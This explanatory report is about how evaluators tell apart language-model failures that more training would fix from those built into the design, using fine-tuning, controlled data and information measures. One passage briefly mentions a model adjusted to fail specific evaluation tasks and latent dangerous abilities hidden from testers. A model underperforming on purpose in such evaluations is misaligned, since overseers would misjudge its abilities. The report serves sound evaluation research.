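# Telling what a language model has not learned from what it cannot learn

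## What kinds of failure can an evaluation reveal?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers use these models to build systems that answer questions, write programs and carry out longer tasks on a computer. Companies, universities and government institutes test the models with evaluations. A model that fails an evaluation may pass it after more training or practice on the same kind of task, or it may keep failing because of something in its design that practice doesn't change. These two kinds of failure call for different responses, but they can produce the same score.

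*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) distinguished "dataset weakness", a blind spot in the training data, from "model weakness", an inherent inability of a family of models. It proposed telling them apart by briefly training a model on the task it had failed. People who test models for dangerous abilities now ask a related question, which is whether a failing model lacks the ability or has it but doesn't show it.

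### Where a model's abilities come from

A model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Its *architecture* is the plan of the computation, which sets how many layers of arithmetic each token passes through and which results feed into which. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that fill in the plan. Engineers choose the architecture before training starts, and training changes only the weights.

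Most changes to a language model's weights happen in *pretraining*. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) describes how the network takes in text a word at a time and assigns probabilities to the next word, and how training then shifts the weights so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability in similar contexts. *Fine-tuning* trains the pretrained model further on chosen examples, such as good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, another form of further training, the model produces its own answers, and training strengthens or weakens its behaviour according to a score.

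A model can also learn a task without changing its weights. A user puts a few solved examples into the prompt (the text the model receives), and the model continues the pattern. Researchers call this few-shot or in-context learning. The gain lasts only while the examples remain inside the *context window*, the limited span of tokens the model can take in at once. *Exposure* means any contact with a task that could improve performance: examples in training, examples in the prompt, or repeated attempts with feedback.

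Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that controls what input a model gets, what it can store and what actions it can take during a test. A model that can run its code and keep notes in a file may score differently from the same model when its first answer is final. To find out whether training has helped, evaluators need a *held-out test*, made of items they kept out of the training, so that memorised answers do not count as ability.

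### Four explanations of a failed test

In an *elicitation failure*, a model has the ability being tested, but the conditions of the test do not bring it out. Bowman's example is the instruction to "think step by step", which lets models solve whole categories of mathematics problems that they otherwise fail. Researchers did not discover that GPT-3 could write out its reasoning in this way until several months after its wide release. An elicitation failure is more likely if the score rises consistently after a change that adds no information about the task, such as a clearer instruction, a repaired tool or more room to write.

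An *acquisition limit* is a failure that goes away when the model gets more exposure of a stated kind and amount. The model may lack a fact, the grammar of a language or a procedure. Rewording the question helps little, but the score on held-out items rises as evaluators add examples that contain the missing information.

An *optimisation failure* occurs when the architecture could represent a solution, meaning that some setting of the weights would pass the test, but training does not find it. The clearest sign is that training runs succeed or fail depending only on their random starting weights. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows up a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models of one size either solve a task reliably or fail it entirely, depending on those starting weights. Success becomes more common as the models get larger. The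 new experiments used Pythia, a family of research models, at sizes from 14 to 410 million weights with ten random starts each. They traced sudden gains to the point in training at which a model learned the attention patterns (rules for which earlier tokens to draw on) that the task needs. These models are very small by current standards, but at any size, if one random start succeeds, the architecture cannot be what stops the others.

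A *structural limit* is a failure that persists under the stated kind of exposure because of a feature that the exposure doesn't change. A score that stays flat during training is weak evidence of such a limit, since a poor training method or too few examples also produce flat scores. The evidence is much stronger if evaluators change only the suspected feature and the failure disappears. A mathematical proof can also establish a structural limit by showing that no setting of the weights in the model's architecture computes the answer.

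Fine-tuning can repair both an elicitation failure and an acquisition limit, so a successful repair does not show which one the model had. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) distinguish eliciting a latent ability from teaching an absent one, and note that both can start from identical scores and improve with more data. They propose to separate the two by measuring how much usable information the training puts into the weights.

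Evaluators often use a coarser scheme. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for autonomous abilities, sorts failures into "spurious", "real" and "tradeoffs". A spurious failure goes away with a little training, a better harness or a bug fix, and the same fix works on nearly every other task. Examples include refusals on ethical grounds and a prompt that cuts off the instructions. Most spurious failures are elicitation failures or faults in the test itself, though METR also counts a few missing general facts, such as the current date, which are small acquisition limits. Real failures have no obvious fix, and the group does not separate acquisition limits, optimisation failures and structural limits. A tradeoff is easy to fix for the task at hand, but the fix may do harm on other tasks. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it uses up its token budget. METR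 calls its recommendations informed guesses and has not confirmed by experiment that these groups are natural ones.

### Relative to which exposure, and how much?

Each label applies to a failure only relative to a model, a kind of exposure and a budget. For example, a failure is an acquisition limit if the model stops failing when given up to the budgeted amount of that kind of exposure. A different model, kind of exposure or budget may change the label.

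Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, give a formal version of the idea under the name "reachability":

$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \; \mathbb{E}_U\big[\,J(A_B(\theta_0; U))\,\big]$$

A model with initial weights θ₀ can be trained by any procedure in a family 𝔄, each with a budget of at most *B*. Its score *J* after training is averaged over *U*, the chance events of training. Reachability, written Reach_B(θ₀), is the highest average score that these procedures can attain. If the pass mark is τ, then *J*(θ₀) < τ ≤ Reach_B(θ₀) means that the model fails now but the allowed training can remove the failure, whether it is an elicitation failure or an acquisition limit. If reachability is below τ, the remedy might be a larger budget, a better procedure or a different design, and the inequality does not show which.

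Two models with the same score can improve by very different amounts with further training. Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints (saved intermediate states) of OLMo, an openly released research model, that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Reachability is defined by average results rather than best runs, so these figures don't measure it exactly. Even so, the checkpoints had the same architecture and the same starting score, so neither explains the difference.

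The same model can also have a structural limit for one kind of exposure and an acquisition limit for another. Suppose a user states a rule at the start of a long session with a model that has frozen weights and a context window of 100,000 tokens. Once the session outgrows the window and the oldest text drops out, the rule is in neither the input nor the weights. Restating it helps only for another 100,000 tokens. The failure to retain the rule is therefore a structural limit for practice in the prompt, caused by the finite window together with the frozen weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so if a few hundred examples are enough to teach the model the rule, the failure is only an acquisition limit for fine-tuning. Whether they are enough has to be tested. A harness that saves the rule in a file and copies it back into the prompt solves the problem without changing the weights or the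 window.

### One low score and the experiments that follow

In an invented example, a model must write 200 short programs in Tarn, an obscure programming language in which the number of spaces between two symbols determines the operation. The prompt includes a manual. The model solves 20 of the problems, or 10%. It solves 190 of the same problems in Python, so it can work out the algorithms but has trouble expressing them in Tarn.

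Elicitation failure is the easiest explanation to check. An evaluator might read the failed answers and find that many contain a correct Tarn program, which the automatic grader rejects because of the commentary around it. The evaluator then fixes the format, raises the output limit and asks for reasoning before the answer, without changing the weights or adding information about Tarn to the prompt. If the score jumps to 70%, most of the failure was due to elicitation.

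If the score stays near 10%, the evaluator can fine-tune on 50, then 500, then 5,000 solved Tarn programs and plot a *learning curve* of the held-out score against the number of examples. An acquisition limit would produce a climb such as 12% to 40% to 75%, but a persistent elicitation failure might too, so a control is useful. Mao and colleagues supply one, reinforcement learning with random rewards, which carry no information about which programs are correct. A large rise under random rewards would suggest that the model already had much of the ability.

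Now suppose the curve is flat, still at 12% after 5,000 examples. To test for an optimisation failure, the evaluator keeps the architecture and the data the same but trains with several random orders of the examples, with different step sizes, and with short programs before long ones. If one run in ten reached 75% on held-out problems, that would show that suitable weights exist and that the other nine runs failed to find them.

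Finally, suppose that every run fails. The evaluator looks for something that none of the runs changed and finds the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. It turns any number of consecutive spaces into a single token, so the model cannot distinguish two spaces from three when reading or writing. The 20 solved problems turn out to need only single spaces. This is a structural limit for every kind of training that keeps the tokeniser. The evaluator next replaces each space with a visible letter in the manual, the training examples and the test, and repeats the fine-tuning. If the score now rises, the tokeniser was the cause.

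A limit of the test conditions is easily mistaken for a limit of the model, as *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) shows. The benchmark tested five leading models on 80 problems in each of five deliberately awkward programming languages. These include Brainfuck, whose programs use eight symbols to work on a tape of memory cells, and Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. All five languages are Turing-complete, so any algorithm that can be written in Python can in principle be written in them. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, but the highest score in the awkward languages was 11.2%, even though the prompt contained the language's documentation. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average, and allowing eight attempts per problem added little more. Sharma and Chopra took these small gains as support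 for a real ceiling on capability.

The programs failed in different ways depending on the language. In Whitespace and the two other rarest languages, 70 to 100% of the attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had syntax errors and never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, which lays a program out on a two-dimensional grid, only 15 to 20% of attempts had syntax errors, while 35 to 60% ran but printed the wrong output. The low scores therefore reflected two different gaps, one in knowing a language's grammar and the other in translating an algorithm into it.

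GPT-5.4 scored far above the earlier ceiling when the harness changed. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models the same problems in four of the languages. Files persisted from one problem to the next, and the models had unlimited runs of a local interpreter and three submissions per problem to a set of hidden tests. GPT-5.4 had solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems from the prompt alone and 6.2% with up to five rounds of feedback. With the new harness it solved 98.8%, with no change to its weights. Much of the gain came from writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems, down from 79. It is hard to say whether the harness elicited an ability the model already had or gave it exposure to the language. It probably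 did both, since every run of the interpreter also gives the model information about the language.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly in the same harness. It solved 4 Brainfuck problems, and 7 when Sharma and colleagues added a library of working helper code. The same library raised the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 to 64. Haiku's score stayed very low even when it was allowed more interpreter runs. Its failure therefore persists under practice within a session, in the amounts tried. The experiment included no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether training on a few thousand Brainfuck programs would remove the failure.

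### What depends on the answer

Forecasting what the next training run will fix requires knowing which kind of failure a model has. Bowman noted in 2023 that a model can consistently fail a task that a new model, trained in the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well. The next run may well fix an acquisition limit if its data include the missing material, but they don't always. Sharma and Chopra chose their languages partly because no developer has a commercial reason to train on them, so such a gap could last through several generations of models even though it would be easy to close. A structural limit remains until someone changes the feature that causes it.

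Developers also need to tell these failures apart, because some cost more to fix than others. They can treat an acquisition limit with new data and an optimisation failure with a different training method, but a structural limit may require designing a new model and training it from scratch. Researchers have disagreed about how often a new design is necessary. Bowman cites a 2022 survey in which 51% of language-technology researchers agreed that some important practical problems would require structure built in by experts.

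When a model fails at a dangerous task, that is good news, but the concern is how easily someone could undo the failure. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with limited resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with little data and computing power, while the barrier is higher and more predictable if they have to teach the model the ability. METR therefore advises evaluators to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of enhancement. Thieves, employees of the developer or users of openly released weights could fine-tune the model, and users of a closed model will try many prompts. A developer might even have adjusted the model so that it fails the particular tasks in the evaluation.

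Public bodies have taken up the same concern. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats prompts, tools and other additions made after training as part of what an evaluation has to explore. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI must use elicitation methods that minimise underestimates and match what potential misusers could do, and the example measures include fine-tuning. Evaluators must still sort the failures that remain, and METR warns that mistakes there can bias the result in either direction. An evaluator who counts a refusal as a real limitation will underestimate the model's abilities, while one who excuses a missing skill as a formatting problem will overestimate them.

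## What does it show when training on the failed task closes the gap?

Training a model on the task it failed is the most direct way to find out what kind of failure it was. The method grew out of work on *challenge datasets*, test sets whose makers alter ordinary items so that a system's score collapses while people still answer correctly. By 2019 researchers had built several of these and cited them as evidence that language systems were brittle. To find out which failures came from weaknesses in the original training data and which from weaknesses in the model, Liu and colleagues trained each model on a small amount of the challenge data and then tested it again.

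### Inoculation by fine-tuning

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model on an ordinary dataset, the original.
2. Measure its score on the original test set and on the challenge test set. The difference is the *performance gap*.
3. Continue training on a few challenge examples that are not in the challenge test set. Stop when the score on a separate set of original items has not improved for five passes through the data.
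4. Measure both scores again.

Performance on the original items determines when training stops, so the procedure needs no extra challenge data and also checks that the model isn't forgetting its first task. Liu and colleagues tried different numbers of examples, up to 1,000, since the amount might affect the conclusion. They also tried several learning rates, which set how much each example changes the model's weights, and reported the rate that gave the best challenge score. Choosing the best rate slightly inflates the scores after this training, but it makes the result more informative when no rate helped.

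If the gap closes and the original score holds, Liu and colleagues conclude that the original training data lacked variety and that the challenge revealed no weakness in the model family. In this report's terms, the failure was an acquisition limit or an elicitation failure. If neither score moves, they infer a fundamental weakness of the model, although a flat score alone is weak evidence of one. If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict. For instance, they may have different mixes of correct answers, or one may have a telltale pattern that the other lacks.

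Most of the experiments used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Two small networks, ESIM and the decomposable attention model, learned the task from MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The experiments then tested both on five challenge sets that Naik and colleagues built in 2018. A sixth set, Adversarial SQuAD, tested two other networks on reading comprehension.

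| Challenge set | What its makers did | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Added "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Gap closes, original score holds |
| Negation | Added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Gap closes, original score holds |
| Spelling errors | Misspelt words | Gap stays, original score holds |
| Length mismatch | Added "and true is true" five times to the premise | Gap stays, original score holds |
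| Numerical reasoning | Wrote pairs about quantities | Gap closes, original score falls |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Added a misleading sentence to the passage | Gap partly closes, original score falls |

ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the number in MultiNLI, to close over 90% of the gap on word overlap and on negation. Networks trained on the original data tend to treat words such as "no" and "not" as signs of a contradiction, and a hundred counterexamples seem to have been enough to undo this.

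ESIM's gap on spelling errors stayed open after training, which suggested a structural limit. The way ESIM represents words can't be the whole explanation. It represents each word as a unit, so a misspelt word may be entirely new to it, but the gap also stayed open when Liu and colleagues built a version that also read words letter by letter. On length mismatch, ESIM had little gap to close, since it scored only 2.5% lower there than on the original test.

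### When the model learns a shortcut

On numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the entire gap for ESIM and 750 did so for the decomposable attention model. It is hard to believe that either network learned arithmetic from so little. Liu and colleagues looked at the dataset more closely and found that three rules answer 82% of its 7,596 items without any calculation, where guessing would answer a third:

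- If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer contradiction. This is right for all 1,235 such items.
- If the hypothesis contains either phrase, answer neutral. This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 items.
- Otherwise answer entailment. This is right for 2,466 of the remaining 3,697 items.

A network that picks up these rules produces much the same learning curve as one that has learned to compare quantities. Testing on held-out items doesn't distinguish the two networks either. The dataset came without a training and test split, so Liu and colleagues trained on a random sample and tested on the rest, and the same phrases give away the answers in both parts.

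Liu and colleagues offer the rules as a possible explanation of what the networks learned. An evaluator could check this with the 1,363 items that the rules get wrong. In one of them, Tim has 350 pounds of cement in the premise and less than 750 in the hypothesis. The rules label the pair neutral because the hypothesis contains "less than", although 350 is less than 750. A network that relies on the rules should fail nearly all of the 1,363 items, while a network that compares quantities should do about as well on them as on the others.

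Other shortcuts need other controls. The evaluator can catch the simplest, always giving the same answer, by counting how often each answer is correct before training. In Naik and colleagues' antonym set, every item is a contradiction, so a model that always gives that answer scores 100% and the evaluator learns nothing from inoculation. If a cue is always in the same place, the evaluator can move it. In Adversarial SQuAD, the misleading sentence always comes at the end of the passage. Fine-tuning on 400 examples closed over 60% of the gap for BiDAF, one of the reading-comprehension networks, though its score on the original test fell by 7%. But Jia and Liang, who made the dataset, had shown that models trained on it learn to ignore the last sentence. A model that uses this shortcut should fail again if the misleading sentence comes first.

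When a little training closes the gap but lowers the original score, Liu and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the challenge set covers one narrow aspect of a skill. This warning is useful, but a network can also close the gap with a shortcut that leaves the original score unchanged. The word-overlap items all contain the phrase "and true is true", which hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so a network could learn to ignore it without doing worse on the original test. The closed gap would then be weak evidence about how the network handles overlapping words in general. A better test would pad the hypothesis with a different phrase.

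### More data and more relevant data

Evaluators can also test for an acquisition limit by changing the pretraining data and retraining the model from scratch. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) did this for English grammar in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 categories of grammatical rule. Each item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

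Renduchintala and Bhatia trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million weights, on 100 million tokens of web text and identified the nine categories in which it scored below 50%. Then, for each category, they trained a new model after replacing 1% of the web text with documents written by another language model. The documents imitated ordinary writing in various genres, but about 3,000 of their sentences contained the target construction. They also trained a control model with the same share of synthetic text, which targeted no particular construction. The architecture, training settings and total amount of text stayed the same.

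Scores rose in eight of the nine categories. The largest gain, from 20.9% to 69.4%, came in sentences where "ever" depends on the position of "only". For example, "Only the boy that Sue knows has ever sung" is grammatical, but "The boy that only Sue knows has ever sung" is not. The control model scored 17.0% in this category, so synthetic text by itself did not help. In another category, about 30 relevant sentences were enough to raise the score from 37.2% to 72.3%.

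These results strongly suggest that missing exposure caused several of the failures, but the repair was less complete than "eight of nine" implies. Two of the eight categories stayed below 50%, two more finished at about 52%, and only four passed 60%. The control scores also differ from the baseline by as much as 11 points, which roughly indicates how far a score can move for reasons unrelated to the grammar.

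The score on the ninth category fell slightly, from 49.0% to 46.0%. This category tests whether a word such as "themselves" matches the subject rather than a nearer noun, as in "The sisters who met Alice admired themselves". Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the nearby noun makes the rule hard to learn and that the model may need far more examples. They didn't test doses above 1%, so their experiment doesn't show whether more examples would help.

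Training on much larger amounts of ordinary text often helped less in the same categories. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the repaired models and for others that Renduchintala and Bhatia tested, including Llama-3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights.

| Category | GPT-2, 100 million tokens | GPT-2, 10 billion tokens | Llama-3 70B, over 15 trillion tokens | GPT-2, 100 million tokens, 1% targeted |
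|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever" with "only" | 20.9 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 69.4 |
| "It's himself that Bill admired" | 37.2 | 36.2 | 49.6 | 78.9 |
| Quantifiers with "there is" | 23.4 | 23.2 | 57.6 | 51.8 |
| Questions about part of a subject clause | 40.4 | 44.5 | 49.9 | 52.2 |

A score well below 50% means that the model regularly prefers the wrong sentence, which ignorance alone would not produce. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) followed such errors through training. They trained OPT, another design by Meta, on 100 million words of general text and tested it on BLiMP at intervals. In 24 of the 67 categories, the model preferred the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training. The main patterns had formed by about step 6,000 of 30,800. Further training corrected an early error in nine categories.

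Manna and colleagues propose that common word pairs cause some of the lasting errors by misleading the model. In one category, the ungrammatical sentences contain pairs such as "What is", which are much more frequent than "What" followed by a noun. Training on targeted text raised GPT-2's score in that category from 46.5% to 62.4%.

If this explanation is right, adding more data and adding more relevant data are different tests. Suppose a corpus contains 30 examples of a construction and 30,000 word pairs that point the other way. A corpus 100 times as large will contain about 3,000 examples and 3 million misleading pairs, so the balance stays the same. Adding 3,000 relevant sentences to the original corpus instead shifts the balance about a hundredfold. A gap that remains after extensive general training may therefore still be an acquisition limit, and a small, well-chosen addition may close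 it.

Some of the test items are poor too. Manna and colleagues note that in the "there is" category, the grammatical sentences often have very strange meanings, while many of the ungrammatical ones are fine on another reading. Targeted training that raises the score on such items may do so partly by fitting the model to the benchmark's quirks.

### Setting the amount of exposure

Retraining a model is expensive, so an evaluator might instead count how often each construction occurs in the existing corpus and check whether the rare ones have low scores. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) show in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* that this can be badly misleading. They generated training text with probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that move at random between a fixed number of states and write a symbol at each move. Because they knew the true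 probability of every symbol, they could measure a network's error separately for each part of the machine.

One of their automata has two branches, one that generates strings containing only *a*'s and one that generates strings with an odd number of *b*'s. To learn the second kind of string, a network must track whether the number of *b*'s so far is odd or even, a task known as parity. Making the parity branch less likely makes parity strings rarer, but it also changes the average string length. A high error on parity could then come from the rarity, the change in length, or a difficulty that parity poses for the architecture.

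To isolate the effect of exposure, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compare two averages:

$$\mu_{\mathrm{obs}} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid D \in \mathcal{P}], \qquad \mu_{\mathrm{int}} = \mathbb{E}[M \mid \mathrm{do}(D \in \mathcal{P})]$$

Here *M* is the network's performance, *D* is the dataset, and 𝒫 is the set of all datasets in which the target occurs, say, exactly 100 times. The observed average, μ_obs, uses datasets that happen to contain 100 occurrences, so automata that tend to produce such datasets count for more. For the interventional average, μ_int, the researchers force every automaton to produce a dataset with exactly 100 occurrences. The difference between the two averages is the error from observing instead of intervening.

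That mistake can reverse the conclusion. In an experiment with random 50-state automata, the networks' error fell as the researchers raised the number of occurrences of a chosen symbol. When they only counted the symbol's natural occurrences, the error rose up to about 250 occurrences and then fell. It rose at first because automata that naturally produce few occurrences are easier to learn for other reasons. An evaluator who relied on counts in that range would wrongly conclude that more exposure makes a symbol harder to learn.

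The parity experiment also compared the transformer, on which current language models are based, with the older LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. As parity strings became more frequent, the transformer's error levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained each architecture at a single size and don't claim to have studied either thoroughly, but they showed that the same controlled exposure can help one architecture much more than another.

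Renduchintala and Bhatia ran an intervention in this sense, because they set the amount of relevant text themselves. Their new documents also differed from the web text in style and origin, so they used a control with random synthetic text to catch any effect of those differences.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Developers also make pretraining data more relevant, usually to raise scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one way to do it. The researchers rank a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, train a classifier to recognise the highest-ranked ones, and keep the 10% of the text that it scores highest. A model trained on this selection is better prepared for the benchmark than one trained on ordinary text, even if neither training set contains test questions.

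In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call all such uses of knowledge about a test "training on the test task". They don't regard it as cheating, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but it makes comparisons hard to interpret, because a performance gap between two models may reflect only how much of this training each received. To correct for this, they fine-tune every model on the same large set of relevant examples before testing any of them.

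They applied it to 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The main tests were MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023, because from about that time developers' reports begin to mention practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into pretraining. To compare the groups at equal computing cost, they fitted this equation:

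$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

*A* is a model's accuracy and *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in its pretraining. When *C* is below the threshold *c*ₑ, accuracy stays at *r*, the accuracy expected from guessing. Above the threshold, accuracy rises with slope α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are on average at the same *C*. The last term, ε, is noise.

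The newer models' advantage, θ, was initially 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning than newer ones.

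The gap would also close if heavy fine-tuning simply covered up real differences between models. To check for this, the researchers ran one follow-up experiment with only older models, fine-tuning some of them on the task. This created gaps of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to those between the older and newer models. More fine-tuning of both groups then removed these gaps.

In another experiment, the researchers changed the form of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage under the usual scoring, which takes the answer with the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Their lead on MMLU shrank to less than one point when the researchers stopped listing the options. Much of the older models'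 deficit on MMLU therefore came from difficulty with the multiple-choice format, and they seem to have learned about as much of the material as the newer models.

Fine-tuning also changed how abilities appeared to depend on scale. Researchers call an ability *emergent* if models stay near chance up to some scale and then improve sharply. On MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models without extra training began to improve at about 1.3 × 10²² training operations, roughly the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. After fine-tuning on 64,000 task examples, the threshold fell to about 5.6 × 10²⁰, the scale of a Pythia model with 410 million weights. Smaller models had scored near chance partly because they hadn't been trained enough on the task.

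When all models are trained on the same examples before a test, the result may depend on which examples the evaluator chooses. Zhang and colleagues, who called this approach "train-before-test", found that models often rank differently on closely related benchmarks and that fine-tuning all the models first brings the rankings closer together. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) builds on their work with a method that uses reinforcement learning at test time instead of example answers, so it needs no training set. Without preparation, models ranked differently on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, and the method made the rankings much more consistent. On a reasoning benchmark, it was also more stable than ordinary fine-tuning. Because the method might overfit the test questions, the researchers repeated the check on held-out sets.

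### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If fine-tuning lets a weaker model pass a test, a stronger model might soon pass it without fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They measure a model's strength by its pretraining loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text. They fine-tune weak models on sets of different sizes and fit two equations together:

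$$\text{score} = s\,\max(E(D) - L,\ 0) + b, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{a} + c$$

*L* is the model's pretraining loss and *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples. *E*(*D*) is the loss at which scores begin to rise after fine-tuning on *D* examples, *b* is the score before the rise, and *s* is the slope of the rise. The fit also determines the constants *k*, *a* and *c*. Fine-tuning on more examples lets models with a higher loss begin to succeed. The researchers then reduce *D* to the few solved examples that fit in a prompt. The resulting *E*(*D*) is their forecast of the loss at which a model will start to pass without fine-tuning.

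Snell and colleagues fitted the equations to checkpoints of the 3-billion-weight version of OpenLLaMA, an openly released model, and compared the forecasts with the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions. They used MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, and CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar. On all four, the forecast came within 0.1 units of loss of the true threshold, their criterion for success. They also tested how early the method works by leaving out the strongest of the small checkpoints. The forecasts were still correct with models trained on about a quarter of the computing power needed to reach the threshold for MMLU and GSM8K, and about half for CommonsenseQA and CoLA.

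That is a short warning time, and even within it the method was not fully reliable. On GSM8K, one forecast failed between two that succeeded. A harder case was APPS, a set of programming problems of which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they could not check this without a larger model trained on the same data. The method also assumes that future models will be built and trained much like the ones it was fitted to. A new architecture or mix of data could move the threshold.

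### What a closed gap licenses

A closed gap proves that some setting of the weights gives the right answers on held-out items, and that training can reach it. A structural limit therefore can't explain the original failure on that test. An optimisation failure in the earlier training is harder to rule out. The original data may have contained enough relevant examples, but the model may have settled on an error before it could learn from them. An evaluator would have to know what the original data contained to distinguish this failure from a shortage of data.

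How much closing the gap proves depends on the test items. ESIM's success on numerical reasoning shows that it can represent some function that answers those items, but three rules about two phrases may account for most of that success. To claim that a model has learned the skill a test is named after, evaluators need items that can't be solved by repeating what the training examples show.

*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for AI agents that learn from experience, is designed to meet this requirement. Each of its 24 groups has five training tasks and five held-out test tasks set in the same simulated business. Individual rules are spread across the training tasks, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. The benchmark also specifies for each group which scored points have a basis in training, what should carry over and what changes. *GDPevo* argues that if the training tasks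 demonstrated the whole test procedure, an agent might improve merely by reusing a template. A lack of improvement would also be uninformative if the two sets had nothing in common, because it would show only that the benchmark had provided nothing useful to learn.

The improved score also applies only to the fine-tuned model. Someone who uses an older model without further training still gets its weak answers to multiple-choice questions, even though fine-tuning would remove the weakness. A successful repair doesn't mean that the developer's next model will pass, either. Fine-tuning on about 30 sentences repaired one of GPT-2's grammatical errors, yet Llama-3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, still scored 49.6% in the same category.

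Finally, the model may have had the ability before fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues leave open why fine-tuning lowers the threshold at which models begin to succeed. It may speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced, or it may bring out an ability already in the weights.

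## Did the training reveal an ability or add one?

Suppose two models score 50% on a set of yes-or-no questions, which is no better than guessing, and both reach 95% after fine-tuning on the same 1,000 examples. One learned the underlying rule in pretraining and needed only a few examples to start applying it. The other had never encountered the rule and learned it gradually over the whole training set. The two models' scores match both before and after training, so they can't show which model had an elicitation failure and which had an acquisition limit. The models differ in how they improved during training and in what they could occasionally do before it.

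### Counting the information a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues measure the improvement in bits. A model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its loss on an example is the negative logarithm (base 2) of the probability it gave to the correct one. A probability of one half means a loss of 1 bit, a quarter means 2 bits, and a probability near 1 means almost none. The loss is also the length of the message needed to tell the correct answer to someone who can already see the model's predictions.

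Suppose Alice has a set of training questions with their answers, while Bob has only the questions. They hold identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Alice encodes the first answer using the model's predictions and sends it. Bob decodes it, both train their copies on that example, and they move on to the next. The copies stay identical, and the messages get shorter as the predictions improve. At the end Bob has the trained model, although Alice never sent him any weights. This is called *prequential coding*, and the total length of Alice's messages is the sum of the model's losses on the examples, each measured just before the model trains on that example.

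Some of those bits say nothing about what the model learned. Even the finished model makes imperfect predictions, so Alice would still need some bits per answer if she used it from the start. Subtracting them gives the *excess description length*, or EDL:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i) - L_{\mathrm{test}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the loss on example *i*, with question *x*ᵢ and answer *y*ᵢ, under the model's weights θᵢ₋₁ before training on that example. *L*_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. If training makes several passes through the data, the sum uses only the first pass, but the final loss is measured after the last.

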